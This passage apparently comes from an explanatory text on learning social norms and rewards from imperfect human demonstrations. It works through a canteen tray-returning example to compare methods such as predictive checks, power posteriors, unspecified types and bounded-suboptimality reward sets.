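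A learner that only needs to identify the best action can tolerate much larger errors. Skalse and Abate prove that such a learner, using the usual choice rule, identifies the best actions correctly for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. A diner who thinks she should return her tray could do so 90% or 55% of the time, for any reason, and the learner would still draw the right conclusion. This guarantee does not cover the forgetful diner, who returns only 20% of trays, or the short-sighted person in *Human irrationality*, who reliably chose the worse reward. They also find that a learner that assumes people always choose the best action tolerates no misspecification.

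A learner may also be able to act well without knowing people's true motives. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) studies agents that assume a list of possible types for the others, update their beliefs about these types, and plan with those beliefs. It gives a condition under which such an agent can complete its task optimally even though every type on its list is false. The condition uses probabilistic bisimulation, which roughly means that two processes move between corresponding states with the same probabilities. For example, a robot that has to keep out of diners' way needs to predict who will walk to the rack. It doesn't need to know whether they go because of a norm or because they like a tidy table, but a learner trying to infer the norm has to tell these motives apart.

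The way a learner combines evidence can also produce false beliefs about types. Albrecht and colleagues show that the usual method, multiplying the probabilities of a person's actions under each type, gives correct beliefs only under certain conditions, and they analyse alternatives for people whose types change at random. They also find in simulations that the prior over types can affect an agent's long-term payoffs, so a modeller can't always rely on data to correct a poor prior.

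The game theorists Kalai and Lehrer proved that a learner's predictions become accurate if, roughly, the learner gives some probability to everything that can really happen. Albrecht and colleagues extend this theorem to their own setting. The condition is demanding because it covers long-run behaviour as well as short records. A learner that allows only for permanent return rates of 90% and 10% gives some probability to every short record, but none to a diner returning 60% of her trays in the long run, as the conditional diners do.

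### Comparing predicted and actual records

A misspecified model can match the overall return rate and still be wrong about individual diners. The modeller can look for this with a predictive check, which means simulating diners from the fitted model and comparing the spread of their records with that of the real ones.

In the canteen with the missing type and 20 costly meals per diner, the two-type model predicts that the number of trays returned per diner in the merged group will have a standard deviation of 1.6, but the actual figure is 3.5. The model also predicts that about 3 diners in 100 will return all 20 trays, but about 18 in 100 do.

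Breaking the comparison down by situation would reveal the false exception. A learner that has accepted the exception predicts that diners will return 14% of trays on Fridays, but they return 32%. With 100 Friday meals, that gap is about five standard errors. The plain rule predicts 62%, so neither candidate is right, and the modeller should look for an explanation outside the list.

This check needs enough meals per diner. With only three meals each, a two-type model can reproduce the results of any three types, so it would pass even with a type missing. A failed check doesn't identify the cause, because too much spread could come from a missing type or from moods that last for a week. The check also can't detect a model that wrongly explains the compliant diners' behaviour by a love of tidiness, because that model predicts the same records as one that explains it by the norm.

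An agent can run a similar test while interacting with people. Albrecht and colleagues describe an algorithm that combines several statistics to compare a hypothesised type's predictions with what the other agent does. It learns during the interaction how large a difference to expect by chance. In their experiments, the algorithm was accurate and needed little computation. A newcomer could use such a test to notice that a particular diner isn't the selfish type, but would then have to work out what type she is.

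### Holding out whole people

Predicting held-out diners' records, which helped to choose the number of types, can also reveal a missing type. In the same canteen, the two-type model typically assigns a new diner's 20-meal record about half the probability that the correct three-type model does.

People in the same canteen share meetings, racks and neighbours, so this test misses errors that affect them all. Holding out a whole canteen, preferably a messier one, is more likely to show that some of the "compliant" diners comply only when enough others do.

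The score also has to include meals where the models' predictions differ. If 19 of every 20 observed meals are by the exit, near the rack, a model that treats compliant diners as selfish will predict those 19 as well as the right model does. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on predictions closely tied to the reward. In the canteen, that means scoring the meals far from the rack separately.

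### Estimating the shares and adding an unspecified type

Estimating the shares from the data corrects the error in the ten-route canteen. Diners who ignore the norm bypass the rack 40% of the time, so if 12% of all routes bypass it, the norm must be ignored at 12/40 = 30% of meals. With this estimate, the evidence correctly favours the norm.

The estimate depends on describing the types correctly. If diners who ignore the norm actually bypass the rack 80% of the time, perhaps because those routes are shorter, the same 12% means that diners ignore the norm at 15% of meals. If a type is missing, the estimated shares of the other types shift to account for its behaviour. In the canteen with conditional diners, the learner estimates that 70% of diners are compliant when the true figure is 50%.

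The modeller can add an unspecified type for people who fit none of the assumed types, with a return rate equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Over 20 meals, this type gives each possible number of returned trays the same probability, 1/21. Suppose its initial share is 5%, and the rest is split 70/30 between a compliant group that returns 85% of its trays and another group that returns 10%. If a diner returns 10 of her 20 trays, the probability that she belongs to the unspecified type is about 94%. Without that type, the model would almost certainly have assigned her to the compliant group and lowered its estimate of that group's return rate.

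If the unspecified type's share grows large, the assumed types are clearly inadequate. But the unspecified type doesn't explain anyone's behaviour, and it may include both forgetful people who accept the norm and people who don't accept it. It also won't include people who behave like an assumed type for a different reason, such as an altruist who returns 95% of her trays and so looks compliant.

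### Giving the data less weight

Miller and Dunson's power posterior, already mentioned as a remedy for extra types, can also limit the damage from other small errors. It approximates what they call a coarsened posterior. Ordinary Bayesian updating asks how probable the observed data are under the model. The coarsened version asks how probable it is that the model would produce data close to those observed. For one convenient measure of closeness, this amounts approximately to raising the likelihood to the power

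α / (α + n),

where n is the number of observations and α expresses how much the modeller trusts the model. However many observations there are, they never count for more than α.

In the ten-route canteen, a learner that wrongly assumes diners ignore the norm at 1% of meals lowers its log-odds for the norm by 0.11 per observation. After 1,000 observations, it gives the norm a probability of practically zero. With an α of 20, the log-odds would typically fall by no more than about 2.1 in total, or from even odds to about 8 to 1 against the norm. The learner would still be wrong, but a few reprimands would be enough to reverse its conclusion.

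This protection also has a drawback when the model is right. With the same α and the correct share, the odds in favour of the norm typically level off at about 47 to 1. Coarsening limits the learner's confidence but can't change which conclusion the data favour.

### Refitting with other types

A modeller who doesn't know which types are right can fit several plausible sets and check whether the norm appears in every fit. One set might have only compliant and selfish diners, another might add careless diners, and a third might add conditional diners instead. In the canteen with the missing type, the estimated penalty for leaving a tray is 5.1 with all three true types, 3.9 when the conditional diners are grouped with the compliant ones, and 3.8 when they are grouped with the selfish ones. The size of the penalty is uncertain, but all three estimates imply a norm against leaving trays.

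The Friday exception, by contrast, appears in models that leave out haste and may disappear once the modeller includes it. When the learned norm depends on the assumed types in this way, the modeller knows what to observe next.

Agreement among the sets of assumed types is reassuring only if the sets differ on the assumption that is wrong. All three versions above assume that people dislike carrying trays across a room, so all three would be wrong if diners enjoyed the walk.

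### Keeping every reward that could be right

Another approach does without a model of how people make mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the modeller to declare how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible behaviour. The method keeps every reward under which nobody falls short by more than the declared amount:

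reward of the best behaviour − reward of the demonstrator's behaviour ≤ declared limit.

Each new demonstrator can only remove rewards from the set of possible rewards. If the declared limits are correct, the true reward always stays in the set. The researchers also prove that the set can shrink towards the right rewards even if no demonstrator is close to perfect, as long as the demonstrators' strengths cover enough different situations.

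One test of the approach used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts. In one version, each simulated demonstrator knew a single shortcut. Performance was measured by how far the ideal route fell short of the best possible score under the learned reward, where zero is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that fits one reward to all the data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The approach also did better when a language model learned to judge arithmetic from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools. The model preferred the perfect answer to a nearly perfect one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% under the standard method.

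In the canteen example, demonstrators differ in their motives and not just in their knowledge. Let v be how much better it is to return a tray than to leave it, on a scale from −1 to 1. A compliant diner who returns 90% of her trays falls short of the best behaviour by 0.1 × v if v is positive and by 0.9 × |v| if v is negative. For a selfish diner who returns 10%, the two factors are swapped. If the modeller assumes that neither diner falls short by more than 0.2, the compliant diner's behaviour rules out values of v below −0.22 and the selfish diner's rules out values above 0.22. The remaining values are consistent with either a norm of returning trays or a norm of leaving them.

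If the true v is 1, the selfish diner falls short by 0.9, so the declared limit was too low and the method has ruled out the true value. The modeller gets no warning, because a reward that values both actions equally satisfies any limit and so the set never becomes empty. Declaring a limit of 0.9 for the selfish diner would fix this, but a modeller who didn't already know the norm couldn't be sure which diner needs the higher limit.

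Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown, and suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring how well the learned reward performs. To choose one reward from the set, they pick the one that most favours the average demonstrator over a deliberately poor baseline, such as random choice. In a hawker centre where diners return 30% of trays, random choice would return 50%, so this rule would pick a reward that favours leaving trays behind.

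The modeller can also ask someone who knows which behaviour is compliant. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents a method for learning from demonstrations that a teacher has labelled as good or bad and, if possible, ranked. The method treats good demonstrations as better than the learner's own behaviour and bad ones as worse, so it doesn't need to guess which demonstrators to imitate. In the experiments, a computer generated the labels and rankings from the true reward. A local could show the newcomer which group is compliant by labelling a few meals, as long as she knows the norm and doesn't just describe her own habits.
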